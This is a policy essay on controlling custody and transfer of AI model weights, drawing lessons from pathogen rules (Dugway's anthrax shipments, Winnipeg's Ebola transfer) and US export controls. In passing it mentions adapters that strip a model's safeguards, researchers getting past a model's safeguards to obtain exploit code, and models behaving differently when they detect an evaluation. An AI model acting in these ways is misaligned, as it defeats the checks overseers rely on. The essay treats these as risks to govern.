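Lermen's group used an adapter, a small file of changes that a user applies to the original weights. For a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, a typical adapter might store two smaller grids of 10,000 by 16, which is 320,000 numbers instead of 100 million. An adapter does nothing without its base model, and customers make many of them, so there is a good case for exempting most adapters. The exceptions are those that strip a covered model's safeguards or add a dangerous skill. If the base model is public, such an adapter is the only part a recipient lacks. The regulations similarly cover nucleic acids that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, as well as the virus itself.

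Custody rules need a threshold for how much of a model someone can hold before the rules apply. The largest models don't fit on one processor, so operators split them into shards. If 16 machines share a two-terabyte model, each holds 125 gigabytes that can't run alone, so it would be pointless to treat every machine as a separate holder. But an exemption for single shards would fail once somebody collected them. The toxin rules limit the total amount under one investigator's control at any time, however many vials it occupies. Custody rules could similarly count the shards that one custodian or administrator can gather, and set the limit well short of the full set. Gromov and colleagues found in 2024 that some open models lost little accuracy on question-answering tests until the researchers had removed up to half of their layers. An incomplete set can therefore still be worth having, although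 a thief may not be able to choose which layers are missing, as the researchers did.

Encrypted files have the strongest claim to exemption, because they are unreadable without the key. If the rules covered them fully, every courier and backup company that handled one would become a custodian of a dangerous model. But someone who obtains the key years later can still decrypt the file, and an outsider can't see when that happens. The best test is probably whether an organisation can decrypt the file. An organisation that has the file and can obtain the key would count as holding a copy, while one that has only the file would have to register it but wouldn't need approval.

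### Dugway's death certificates

All of these exemptions rely on someone's assurance that a file is harmless. The pathogen rules' exemption for dead organisms relies on a similar assurance, and that exemption failed at Dugway Proving Ground for more than a decade.

Between 2004 and 2015, Dugway's Life Sciences Division prepared 86 lots of gamma-irradiated anthrax spores, according to the executive summary of the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). The lots went to laboratories that were developing ways to detect and counter biological weapons. Dead spores are useful for this work because their outer shell survives, a Pentagon official explained at a July 2015 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Continuing Concerns with the Federal Select Agent Program* (2016). After irradiating a lot, Dugway tested it for live spores, found none and issued a "death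 certificate". Since non-viable anthrax is not a select agent, Dugway could ship the lots without a Form 2, and the recipients did not have to register.

On May 22, 2015, a private company told the CDC that it had grown live anthrax from one of these shipments. At a Pentagon briefing that July, Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work said the Maryland company had tested the spores only because they arrived without a certificate, BuzzFeed News reported. If so, the company found the live anthrax because its shipment lacked the paperwork that the other recipients had received.

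Dugway still had 33 of the 86 lots. It retested them with a new method from CDC, and 17 contained live spores in low concentrations. Nobody could retest the other 53, so the number of live lots could be from 17 to 70. The four Defense Department laboratories that produced dead anthrax had made 149 lots since 2003, of which 96 were still available, according to U.S. Forces Korea's *Work Vows DoD's Live Anthrax Incident 'Will Never Happen Again'* (2015). All 63 available lots from the other three laboratories tested negative.

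GAO counted 575 shipments of live anthrax between 2004 and 2015 to 194 laboratories and contractors in all 50 states and nine foreign countries. In July 2015, when 192 recipients had been identified, Dugway had supplied only 86 of them directly. Those 86 had passed samples on to the other 106, and under the exemption these transfers needed neither approval nor a federal form to record them. Nobody fell ill, although 31 people took precautionary treatment, and the Army concluded that the shipments had posed no risk to public health.

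The Pentagon's first review put most of the blame on the test. Dugway cultured only 5% of each sample, the smallest share of the four laboratories, according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. It also began testing very soon after irradiation, although damaged spores can take longer to start growing. BuzzFeed reported from the review's technical appendix that no radiation dose used at the four laboratories was enough to kill batches of more than 100 million spores, and some of Dugway's batches held as many as 100 billion.

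Dugway's own records showed that irradiation often failed to kill the spores. Its officials first told investigators that this happened 2% to 3% of the time, but the investigators found that the figure was 21%. Staff irradiated the failed batches again. A CDC official told the House hearing that they should have recognised the repeated failures as a sign that the method had too little margin for safety.

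In July 2015 Work said the review had found no malfeasance. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, called this explanation a whitewash. But that December the Army's investigation found that some staff had "manipulated and carelessly generated critical documents", including the death certificates. The full report said that staff "regularly manipulated data" in these records, according to Army Times' *Egregious safety failures at Army lab led to anthrax mistakes* (2016). The Army identified twelve people it should consider holding accountable, including two former commanders of the site.

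In 2007, a Dugway worker testing a batch that the laboratory had treated with chlorine dioxide saw anthrax growing in one tube, threw that tube away and falsely certified the rest. The batch went to Lawrence Livermore, where scientists found live spores. Three years later, Dugway misused another exemption when it sent out a vial containing a regulated amount of botulinum toxin with a packing slip that listed an exempt amount. Dugway was not fined in either case because it belongs to the government, and inspectors did not discover the wider problem in the years that followed.

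Even so, the Army would not say that honest paperwork would have prevented the shipments. A technician could follow the procedure, see no growth, sign a truthful certificate and still send out live anthrax. An auditor who checks certificates against laboratory notebooks will catch forged results, but not a truthful certificate based on a test that was too weak to support its conclusion.

### How a 5% sample misses live spores

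The test could easily miss live spores. Suppose ten live spores remain in a batch, spread at random, and the laboratory tests 5% of it. Each spore has a 95% chance of being in the untested part, so the chance that all ten are there is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The laboratory would therefore certify about six in ten such batches as dead.

That assumes the test detects every live spore in the sample. If damaged spores grow so slowly that the test detects only half of them, the chance of missing all ten rises to 0.975¹⁰, or about 78%. The laboratory would have to test 26% of the batch to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of ten healthy spores. If only one spore was alive, it would have to test 95%. The law allowed no live spores in unregistered laboratories. The Army pointed out that only testing the whole batch could guarantee there were none, which would leave nothing to send.

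The same arithmetic makes the 21% failure rate more alarming, because a laboratory that often sees failures should trust its passes less. If every bad batch held ten live spores, the test would catch about 40% of bad batches. For 21% of all batches to fail, roughly 52% would have to be bad, and about 40% of those that passed would still contain live anthrax. These figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows how many spores Dugway's batches held.

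HHS changed the rules in response. Dead material is now exempt from regulation only after a "validated inactivation procedure", a method that the laboratory has confirmed by testing for survivors. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, each sample needs a certificate with the date, a description of the method, and the responsible investigator's name and signature. A copy must accompany the material. The rule took effect on March 21, 2017, after a month's delay, according to HHS.

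The final rule was weaker than the proposal. HHS had wanted each laboratory to work out a "kill curve" for every agent, showing how survival falls as the dose rises, and to test representative samples of the material it inactivated. HHS dropped both requirements after scientists objected that kill curves do not suit every method and that testing would use up scarce samples. Laboratories validate their own procedures and review them every year, and federal inspectors may look at the data. HHS also conceded in the Federal Register that no test can demonstrate full sterility, and asked for a risk "as low as realistically possible". The new standard is more honest than the old one, but it leaves each laboratory to judge how much testing is enough.

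A stricter provision requires a laboratory to test every sample if it only filters an agent out of a liquid, without killing it first. Reporting also improved. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) identified eleven cases of incomplete inactivation between 2003 and 2015, in addition to the ten the programme knew of. The reporting forms had not asked laboratories to identify such cases. Now a laboratory must notify the programme immediately if it can't explain a failure, or if it learns of one after the material has moved.

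### Certifying that a model lacks a capability

A developer could issue a similar certificate stating that a version of a model lacks some dangerous ability because the developer filtered its training data or trained the ability away. The recipient would then need no custody measures. Like the 2017 certificate, it should state what the developer did, when, and who is responsible. It should also list failed attempts. If a developer retrains and retests a model until one version passes, the pass is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason as at Dugway.

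The developer has an important advantage over Dugway because it can ship the same model it tested. Dugway's tests used up the spores, so it always shipped spores that it had not examined. Testing leaves a model intact, and a matching fingerprint shows that the recipient's file is identical to the tested one. All copies of a version are identical, so a fault that one recipient finds is present in every other copy.

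But nobody can test 100% of a model's behaviour, because there are too many possible prompts. If 300 randomly chosen prompts produce no dangerous answer, a tester can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such prompts would. A recipient who sends 100,000 prompts could still get several hundred dangerous answers without contradicting that result. The calculation also applies only to randomly chosen prompts, and a malicious user will search for ones that work. Unlike spores, a model may also behave differently if it detects signs of an evaluation.

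Retraining is the more serious difficulty for custody, because a recipient of weights can do it out of the developer's sight. Questioning a model shows only how it behaves as delivered. To support an exemption, testers would have to try to restore the missing ability, with at least the money, data and skill that a determined recipient might have. The certificate should record how hard they tried, and it needs an expiry date because it would go out of date as retraining methods improved.

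A certified model should stay in the registry of copies even if its transfer needs no approval, just as the sender of an exempt amount of toxin must still record the recipient. After the Dugway incident became public, CDC had to trace samples through laboratories that had passed them on as harmless. If a developer learns that one of its certificates is wrong, it will need to tell everyone holding a copy of the model that same day, including those who received it from someone else.

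## Checking the recipient and agreeing the terms

Once a developer knows that its rules cover a model, it has to decide whether a particular organisation should have a copy. Developers' published safety policies give little help with this. METR, a US organisation that tests AI models, compared 12 policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that 11 had measures to secure weights, which it described as keeping them from unauthorised people. An organisation that receives the weights by agreement is authorised, so a developer could prevent all theft and still give a copy to an organisation it had barely checked.

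### Whether the recipient needs a copy

The sender should first find out whether querying a hosted model would serve the applicant's purpose, because if it would, there is no need to transfer the weights or arrange custody. An application that says only "research" or "internal use" is too vague to settle this. The applicant should describe the task, the data, the number of users and how long the work will last, so that one of the sender's engineers can judge whether the work requires the weights. A company that wants to train a model on its own invoices can often do so through a hosted service, which keeps the retrained weights on the operator's machines. If the company is worried about confidentiality, a private instance like Sandia's may be enough.

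Some reasons for wanting a copy of the weights are stronger. Venado has no connection to outside networks, so its users can't query a model hosted elsewhere. Other customers fear losing the service. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended two of its models for all customers after the US Commerce Secretary ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI. A foreign hospital that had built its records system around one of those models would have had good reason to want its own copy. But if the hospital had one, the developer could not cut it off for misuse. The hospital could address much of its concern without a transfer by keeping an open model in reserve.

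### Who the recipient is

The supplier that accepted Larry Wayne Harris's order for plague bacteria took his word that he ran a laboratory. A sender of model weights can easily avoid that mistake. It should take the recipient's legal name and registration number from an official register, and confirm the request through contact details it found itself, not those on the application. The legal name may differ from the familiar one. Triad National Security runs Los Alamos for the government, so an agreement about the copy of the weights on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer has to bind Triad and say what happens if another contractor takes over.

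The sender also needs to know who controls the recipient, including through any chain of parent companies. That can change quickly. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so a January check of xAI's owners would have been out of date by March. The agreement should therefore require the recipient to give notice before its ownership changes, early enough for the sender to withdraw the copy.

Security is harder to check than identity. A questionnaire contains only what the recipient believes or wants the sender to believe. A certificate is better, but an auditor usually examines only the systems the recipient chose to include, which may not be the ones that will hold the weights. The best evidence comes from independent testers who attack the actual machines before the weights arrive. They could try to copy out a two-terabyte dummy file, as large as the model, and see whether anyone notices. A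 good result shows only that those testers failed at that time, so the sender should ask for the full report, including the faults they found, and set a date for the next test.

Finally, the sender needs a list of everyone who will have access to the weights. As under the US pathogen rules, the list should name the people who will use the model and anyone else who could copy the file, such as system administrators and contractors who run the backups. A private sender has no equivalent of the FBI's records check, so it must rely largely on the recipient to screen its own staff, although it can refuse a list that is too long.

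### Winnipeg's shipment to Wuhan

On March 31, 2019, Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg sent live Ebola and Henipah viruses to the Wuhan Institute of Virology on an Air Canada flight. Henipah viruses include Nipah, which kills a large share of the people it infects. The laboratory belongs to the Public Health Agency of Canada, and internal emails that the agency gave to Parliament show how its staff checked the recipient.

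In May 2018 Xiangguo Qiu, a Winnipeg scientist who worked with the institute, passed on its request for the viruses. Her colleague David Safronetz asked for a letter from Wuhan's biosafety officer. He added that, for this sort of material, he did not personally believe in material transfer agreements, which are contracts that set out what a recipient may do with samples. Another email from the Public Health Agency of Canada shows that in June the institute drafted its own request letter and biosafety statement and asked Qiu whether they would be satisfactory.

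The Wuhan institute was the first to press for a transfer agreement, because Chinese import officials required one. It sent a draft in July. Qiu replied that no scientist at the laboratory had authority to sign it and that the agency's intellectual property office would take a long time. She also saw no need for one, since nobody owned the rights to viruses from an outbreak. The institute offered to draft an agreement "between scientists" instead.

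On September 12 Safronetz wrote that he trusted the Wuhan laboratory and was willing to sign the transfer form himself. Two days later Matthew Gilmour, the Winnipeg laboratory's scientific director general, objected that Wuhan had said it had certification but had not supplied any. He asked what the work was and why the institute needed Canadian samples when laboratories closer to it probably had the same viruses. He also wanted a transfer agreement rather than general assurances about storage and use. Safronetz answered that nothing would leave without the proper documents, including a transfer agreement.

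The viruses left without a transfer agreement. In 2021 the agency's president, Iain Stewart, told a parliamentary committee that the shipment had the necessary approvals, including the laboratory's own transfer authorisation. According to the Special Committee on Canada-China Relations' *Evidence* (2021), he said that the file also held a laboratory certification and a letter from the laboratory's director, both fully redacted. He added that the rules did not require a transfer agreement, which mainly protects intellectual property. Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2024) list the other papers, some of which concern the journey, such as the emergency response plan and the dangerous goods declaration. If the recipient's country had no certification scheme, the laboratory could accept a letter from the recipient's own director or biosafety officer as evidence that the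 recipient could handle the viruses.

Winnipeg therefore had good evidence that the box would travel safely, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to the viruses afterwards. According to testimony on openparliament.ca (2021), Wuhan promised in its letter to use them only for research on medical countermeasures and not to pass them on. But a promise in a request letter gives the sender no agreed right to inspect the material or get it back. The Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* defended the decision, describing the leadership's questions as proper stewardship and saying that the management team approved the transfer after due diligence. That is partly fair, because Gilmour asked the right questions and the file eventually contained a certification. On the transfer agreement, however, Stewart answered only that the rules did not require one. The laboratory has since made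 such agreements mandatory, and a new security committee reviews every new collaboration.

The approvers also needed to know more about Qiu, who had proposed the transfer. A 2024 committee report of the House of Commons of Canada recorded that she had applied to a Chinese state recruitment programme through the Wuhan institute by January 2018. The health agency learned of the application only during its later investigation. In December 2018 the agency's president approved an inquiry into Qiu and her husband, who also worked at the laboratory. On March 23, 2019, eight days before the viruses left, the investigators recommended a fuller investigation. Officials say the shipment was unrelated to the agency's decision to dismiss the couple in 2021, and Gilmour told the committee that he had been concerned about the unfamiliar laboratory, not Qiu. Even so, an open inquiry into the person proposing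 a transfer is a good reason to delay it.

### Who should approve the transfer

A developer that lets the team negotiating a deal approve the transfer can get a quick decision from the people who know the recipient and its purpose best, but those people also have the most to gain from approving it. A sales manager with a target or a scientist who wants to help a collaborator will tend to read a vague answer generously. Safronetz's emails offered his own trust in the Wuhan laboratory as the reason to sign, though he may have been right about it.

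An independent security officer has no stake in the deal and knows what to look for. Without such a check, an organisation can miss even a plain legal duty for years. Princeton University exported animal pathogens 37 times between 2013 and 2018 without the licences it needed, and paid $54,000 to settle the case, according to Berkeley Lab's *Biosafety/Export Control Collaborations* (2021). A security officer may refuse too many transfers, however, because managers will blame the officer for a leak but rarely for a useful project that never happened. The officer is also no longer independent if they report to the head of sales.

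Requiring two people to approve a transfer protects against one who is careless, bribed or under pressure. Suppose each approver misses one bad recipient in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in 25, but if the second signs because the first has signed, the pair will still miss one in five. Two managers from the same team are likely to make the same mistakes, and so are two people from different teams who read the same unverified letter. When Winnipeg's management team approved the Wuhan transfer, much of its information about the recipient came from the recipient itself.

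The business team should vouch for the purpose of the transfer and the security officer for the recipient's ability to protect the weights, and neither should be able to release them alone. Each should record the evidence behind their decision. If either makes approval conditional on a document, such as a signed agreement, the release should stay blocked until that document is on file. A chief executive may need the power to overrule a refusal, but should have to do so in writing.

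### What the agreement should say

CDC's *Material Transfer Agreement*, a 2016 template contract for select agents and other controlled material, is a useful starting point for an agreement to transfer weights, partly because of what it leaves out.

| Term | What an agreement for weights should settle | CDC's model agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Material | The exact version, identified by fingerprint | Samples described in an appendix, with their progeny and unmodified derivatives |
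| Sites | Named buildings and machines | The named investigator's laboratory |
| Uses | Permitted tasks, users and end date | One described research project, with no commercial use |
| Copying | Maximum number of working copies and backups | No limit on the amount grown |
| Fine-tuning | Whether the recipient may retrain, compress, merge or distil the model, and who controls the results | Limits on sharing derivatives that contain any of the original genetic sequence |
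| Onward transfer | None without the sender's written approval | The same, by a formal amendment |
| Inspection | What the sender may examine, where and at how much notice | No provision |
| Incident notice | A deadline in hours, covering suspected losses too | Immediate notice of loss or theft, but only for certain exports |
| End of custody | Return or deletion of every copy, with evidence | Disposal as CDC directs after the project or three years, whichever comes first |

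CDC can leave out some of these terms because federal law already makes US laboratories report losses and admit inspectors. A developer that sends weights to a private company can't count on either, so it has to write both duties into the contract.

The limit on copies needs care because ordinary computing makes copies all the time. Loading a model puts its weights into the memory of many processors, and a backup system may duplicate the disc every night. If a clause forbids all copying, the recipient will breach it on the first day, and nobody will take it seriously after that. It is better to allow the copies that the service needs, name the machines that hold them and require approval for any other copies.

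Fine-tuning is likely to be the hardest term to negotiate. A bank that trains a model on its customers' records will not want to give the result to the developer, who in turn will not want the bank to keep a derivative of its model indefinitely. The agreement can let the bank keep its training data and any separate adapter, but require it to delete the combined weights when the contract ends. Student models, which are trained on the original model's outputs, need their own clause because a ban on sharing derivatives may not cover them.

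Recipients can reasonably object to inspection because a sender's inspectors might see trade secrets or, at a weapons laboratory, classified work. The parties can agree on an outside inspector with the right clearance who reports only whether the recipient has kept the terms. A recipient that refuses every form of inspection is asking the sender to rely entirely on its word, and the approvers should know that before they sign.

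The right people also have to sign. CDC's form has signature lines for the recipient's scientist, its biosafety official and an official who can bind it, and for a scientist and an authorised official at CDC. The Wuhan institute offered an agreement "between scientists", which would have left out the people with authority to commit either institution. For weights, the person who runs the recipient's machines should also sign, because a lawyer could promise to stop backups without knowing whether the system allows it.

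### LLaMA and the limits of a contract

In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for it. Meta said it would decide case by case and consider people from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. The licence allowed only non-commercial research. Meta therefore considered applicants' affiliation and purpose, but it is not publicly known how thoroughly it verified them or whether it checked anyone's computer security.

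About a week later, somebody posted the weights publicly on BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, but these notices could not recover copies that people had already saved. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) classify the leak as accidental exposure, caused by human and technical errors and inadequate protection. That describes Meta's side of the leak, but whoever uploaded the files presumably meant to, and checking an applicant's university email address would not have revealed that intention.

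The risk of a leak depends on the number of recipients as well as their reliability. Suppose each recipient has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the weights, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak is then about 1% with ten recipients and about 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) with a thousand. Careful vetting might reduce the risk from each recipient, but a programme open to researchers everywhere would need extremely reliable recipients.

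If a sender can prove a breach, a court may order the recipient to stop using the model, delete its copies and pay damages. The contract can also oblige the recipient to hand over logs and cooperate with an investigation, which may be more useful than damages in the first few days. None of this binds a stranger who downloads the file. Copyright or trade secret law might, but the sender would first have to find the stranger, perhaps in a country whose courts will not help. Remedies against the recipient may also be limited. For example, US courts can generally order a federal agency to pay damages for breach of contract but not to perform the contract.

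Damages are also a poor measure of the harm. A court would normally compensate the developer for its own losses, such as lost sales, but not the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the leaked model, because they are not parties to the agreement. The recipient may have capped its liability, or be too small to pay. A dishonest recipient will also weigh any penalty by the chance of having to pay it. If it expects the sender to prove a breach one time in twenty, a $100 million penalty has an expected cost of only $5 million. That is a small fraction of the reported cost of training GPT-4, so keeping a secret copy could still seem worthwhile.

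A contract works best on honest recipients. It makes clear to their staff that they must not put the weights on a new server or lend them to a subsidiary, and that they must tell the sender if a drive goes missing. To stop a dishonest recipient, the sender needs to withhold the copy or use technical controls on it.

### Access for evaluators

Evaluators complicate this approach because the sender has an interest in their findings. A developer that refuses an evaluator access may be protecting its weights or avoiding an unwelcome result, and outsiders can't easily tell which. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving independent evaluators sufficient access, in some cases to a model's internal workings and to versions without safeguards. As RUSI notes, nobody has settled what counts as adequate access, and each developer sets its own terms.

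Hurel and colleagues tried to give these decisions a common basis. Their report for RUSI, which Google supported, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in total. It covers private evaluators and closed models, not government regulators. It uses three levels of access. At the first, an evaluator sends questions and reads the answers. The second adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and may allow fine-tuning. The third gives full access to the model's weights, architecture and internal calculations.

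Their matrix rates the risks of each type of access. These are some of the ratings:

| Evaluator's access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Access that continues after approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Medium | Not applicable | Low | Medium |
| Reading the model's internals | High | Not applicable | High | Not applicable |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium | High |
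| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the authors' indicative judgements, not measured rates, and one of them is misleading for custody. The matrix treats continued access as not applicable to an evaluator who reads the internals. This makes sense only if the evaluator reads the weights on someone else's machine. An evaluator who takes away a copy keeps access until it deletes that copy, whatever the agreement says. The matrix does not distinguish between reading weights and holding them, which is the most important difference for a sender.

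Most tests don't require the evaluator to hold the weights. Queries are enough to find out whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen, or whether a clever prompt gets past its safeguards. A test of how cheaply someone could retrain the model to remove those safeguards needs fine-tuning, which the developer can provide on its own machines. An evaluator looking for hidden behaviour in the model's internal calculations has to run its own software next to the weights, but can do so at the developer's site, in an environment that lets results out but not the model. Hurel and colleagues recommend such "no-export environments", along with passwords that expire automatically and a security assessment of the evaluator before access begins.

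An evaluator has a good reason to hold its own copy of a model when its test must stay secret from the developer. A government laboratory, for example, may have classified questions about nuclear weapons that it can't send to a company's server. If there is no cleared facility that both sides can use, the laboratory needs its own copy. Another good reason is that the test concerns the recipient's own installation, because a model on an isolated network may have different software and safeguards from the hosted version. Distrust of the developer is a weaker reason. An evaluator may fear that the company will swap in a better-behaved model or watch the tests and prepare for them, but testing at a neutral site, with a fingerprint check on the model, would address much of that fear without giving the evaluator a copy.

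Hosting also helps small evaluators, few of which could afford a building that would stop a state-backed thief. But the developer may see everything they do, so the agreement should restrict who at the company can read the evaluator's logs and when. It also needs a rule about publication. Hurel and colleagues suggest that evaluators report dangerous capabilities to the developer within a set number of hours, and that developers protect good-faith researchers from legal action. CDC's agreement gives the provider thirty days to check a paper for confidential information, but no right to block its conclusions. Evaluators should insist on the same limit, since a developer could otherwise suppress a bad result using a clause written to protect its weights.

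## When a government must approve the transfer

Transferring model weights can require a government's permission as well as agreement between the sender and recipient. In the United States, any such requirement comes from export control law. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) restrict exports of civilian technology that could also serve military purposes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the regulations and issues the licences.

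The pathogen rules also cover transfers inside the country, but weights have no domestic equivalent of Form 2. OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos and Anthropic's use of a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee both stayed inside the country, so export law applied only if a foreign national received the weights.

### A file abroad, a foreign employee and a query

Sending weights to another country is an export, whether they go on a physical drive or over a network. This is true even if a developer copies them to its own servers in Ireland and no other organisation takes custody. But many exports need no licence. Whether an export needs one depends on how the regulations classify the item, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. An item that isn't on the control list can go to most recipients in most countries without a licence.

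Moving a file of model weights abroad does not count as an export if the sender encrypts it from end to end to an accepted standard and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. Giving someone abroad the key needs the same permission as sending the readable file.

An export can also take place entirely within the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Lawyers call this a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident. If exporting a model's weights to India required a licence, a developer would need one before showing the weights to an Indian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco.

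But the employee has to receive the technology. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it reveals nothing. A foreign administrator who could copy the weights but never opened the file might not have received an export, although the ability to copy them would count as access under the pathogen rules. The pathogen test is better for custody, because once an administrator has copied the file it is too late to refuse access.

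The legal classification of weights is also unsettled. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. Weights resemble object code in this respect. If a court classified them that way, a developer could give them to a foreign employee in California without a licence, although sending them abroad might still need one. The more common view is that weights are technology, because weights and architecture together make up the whole working model. On that view, access to weights is probably a release, according to the Harvard Law Review.

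Someone who queries a hosted model receives only its answers. For many years BIS treated such remote use as a service outside export control, and companies relied on that until June 2026.

### Classification 4E091

The one US export rule written specifically for weights treated them as technology. BIS created classification 4E091 in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which was mostly about advanced chips. A company needed a licence to export a closed model's weights to any country if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for recipients based in close allies. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold.

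BIS exempted open weights because it judged that the benefits of publishing them "currently outweigh the risks", as quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. According to the same essay, a further exemption covered nearly all derivatives made by fine-tuning. A developer might have needed a licence to send a closed model to one foreign hospital under strict terms, but could have published the same weights worldwide without one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argued that developers lose control once they publish, and that export controls help only at the right chokepoints. Handing over a closed model is one of those chokepoints, because the sender can still refuse.

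No company had to comply with 4E091. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but BIS gave exporters until May 15 to comply with most of it, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*. On May 13, Commerce announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

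4E091 remained formally in force because a press release does not repeal a regulation. The law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk they ran by ignoring it. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on February 26, 2026 and withdrew it fifteen days later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) confirmed that the old rule was still formally in force in mid-2026.

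On November 19, 2026, eighteen months after the announcement, an interim rule on remote access to chips formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule and removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Since then, the US control list has had no entry written for model weights. BIS can still require a licence for particular recipients, countries or uses, as it did against one company in June 2026.

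### The June 2026 letters

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer systems. Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

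Three days after the release, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which is a notice telling a named company that it needs a licence for stated items or transactions. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could have either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The requirement also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

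The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It later reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The government has not published the evidence needed to compare the two accounts.

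Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees, or to organisations listed in an annex to his second letter and their foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained under export control, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

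Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. DW, citing a letter that Reuters had seen, reported that the company had also agreed to proactively look for and deal with security risks. Access returned on July 1.

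Lutnick first freed the version with fewer safeguards, although both versions run on the same underlying model. This order is sensible for a hosted service, because a short list of known defenders is easier to supervise than the general public, but it makes much less sense for weights. The exemption also didn't distinguish access to the model from a copy of its weights. It covered exports of "the Claude Mythos 5 Model", which, read literally, would have let Anthropic send the weights to every organisation in the annex. Anthropic only restored access, but an approval meant for custody should state whether it allows access or a copy of the weights.

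### Whether a query is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for Lutnick's first letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS demand a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown considered the concern about military intelligence reasonable for a model with strong hacking abilities, but found no precedent for applying section 744.22 to every foreign person worldwide.

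Both grounds require an export. When a user in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the server and only text crosses the border. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have that power.

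Commerce could argue that access gives away the technology gradually, through distillation. Harvard Law Review replies that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to source code. This comparison somewhat understates the risk, because distillation can work very well, as DeepSeek's small models showed. But the test under the present rules is whether somebody released the technology, and a user who might later reconstruct part of it has not yet received it.

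The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. A detailed answer about weapons design could well qualify. Lutnick's letter did not rely on this theory. It named two models but did not name any controlled items that their answers might help to build.

The case for controlling weights is independent of this. Anyone who receives the file has the working model, can run it without the developer and can pass it on. BIS had already classified weights as technology once, in 4E091, whereas Mayer Brown describes controlling a model separately from its weights or source code as new. A court could reject the June order as applied to customers and still accept that Anthropic would have needed a licence to send the weights to Toronto. Commerce would still have to justify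 requiring a licence for that recipient, since not all exports are controlled.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in the US with developers in Canada, sued the government on June 23, asking the federal court in Washington to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement (Stanciuc, *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown*, 2026). In its complaint, the company argues that the order exceeds the Export Control Reform Act and that a different statute protects the model as "informational materials" (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026).

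Lutnick withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left the court little to cancel, and no ruling on the order's legality is publicly known. The company might still argue that Commerce could send a similar letter at any time. The Export Control Reform Act is another obstacle, because it exempts most licensing decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies. A challenger mainly has to show that Commerce went beyond its powers or violated the Constitution, and can't win just by showing that the decision was unreasonable.

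### The November 2026 rule and controls elsewhere

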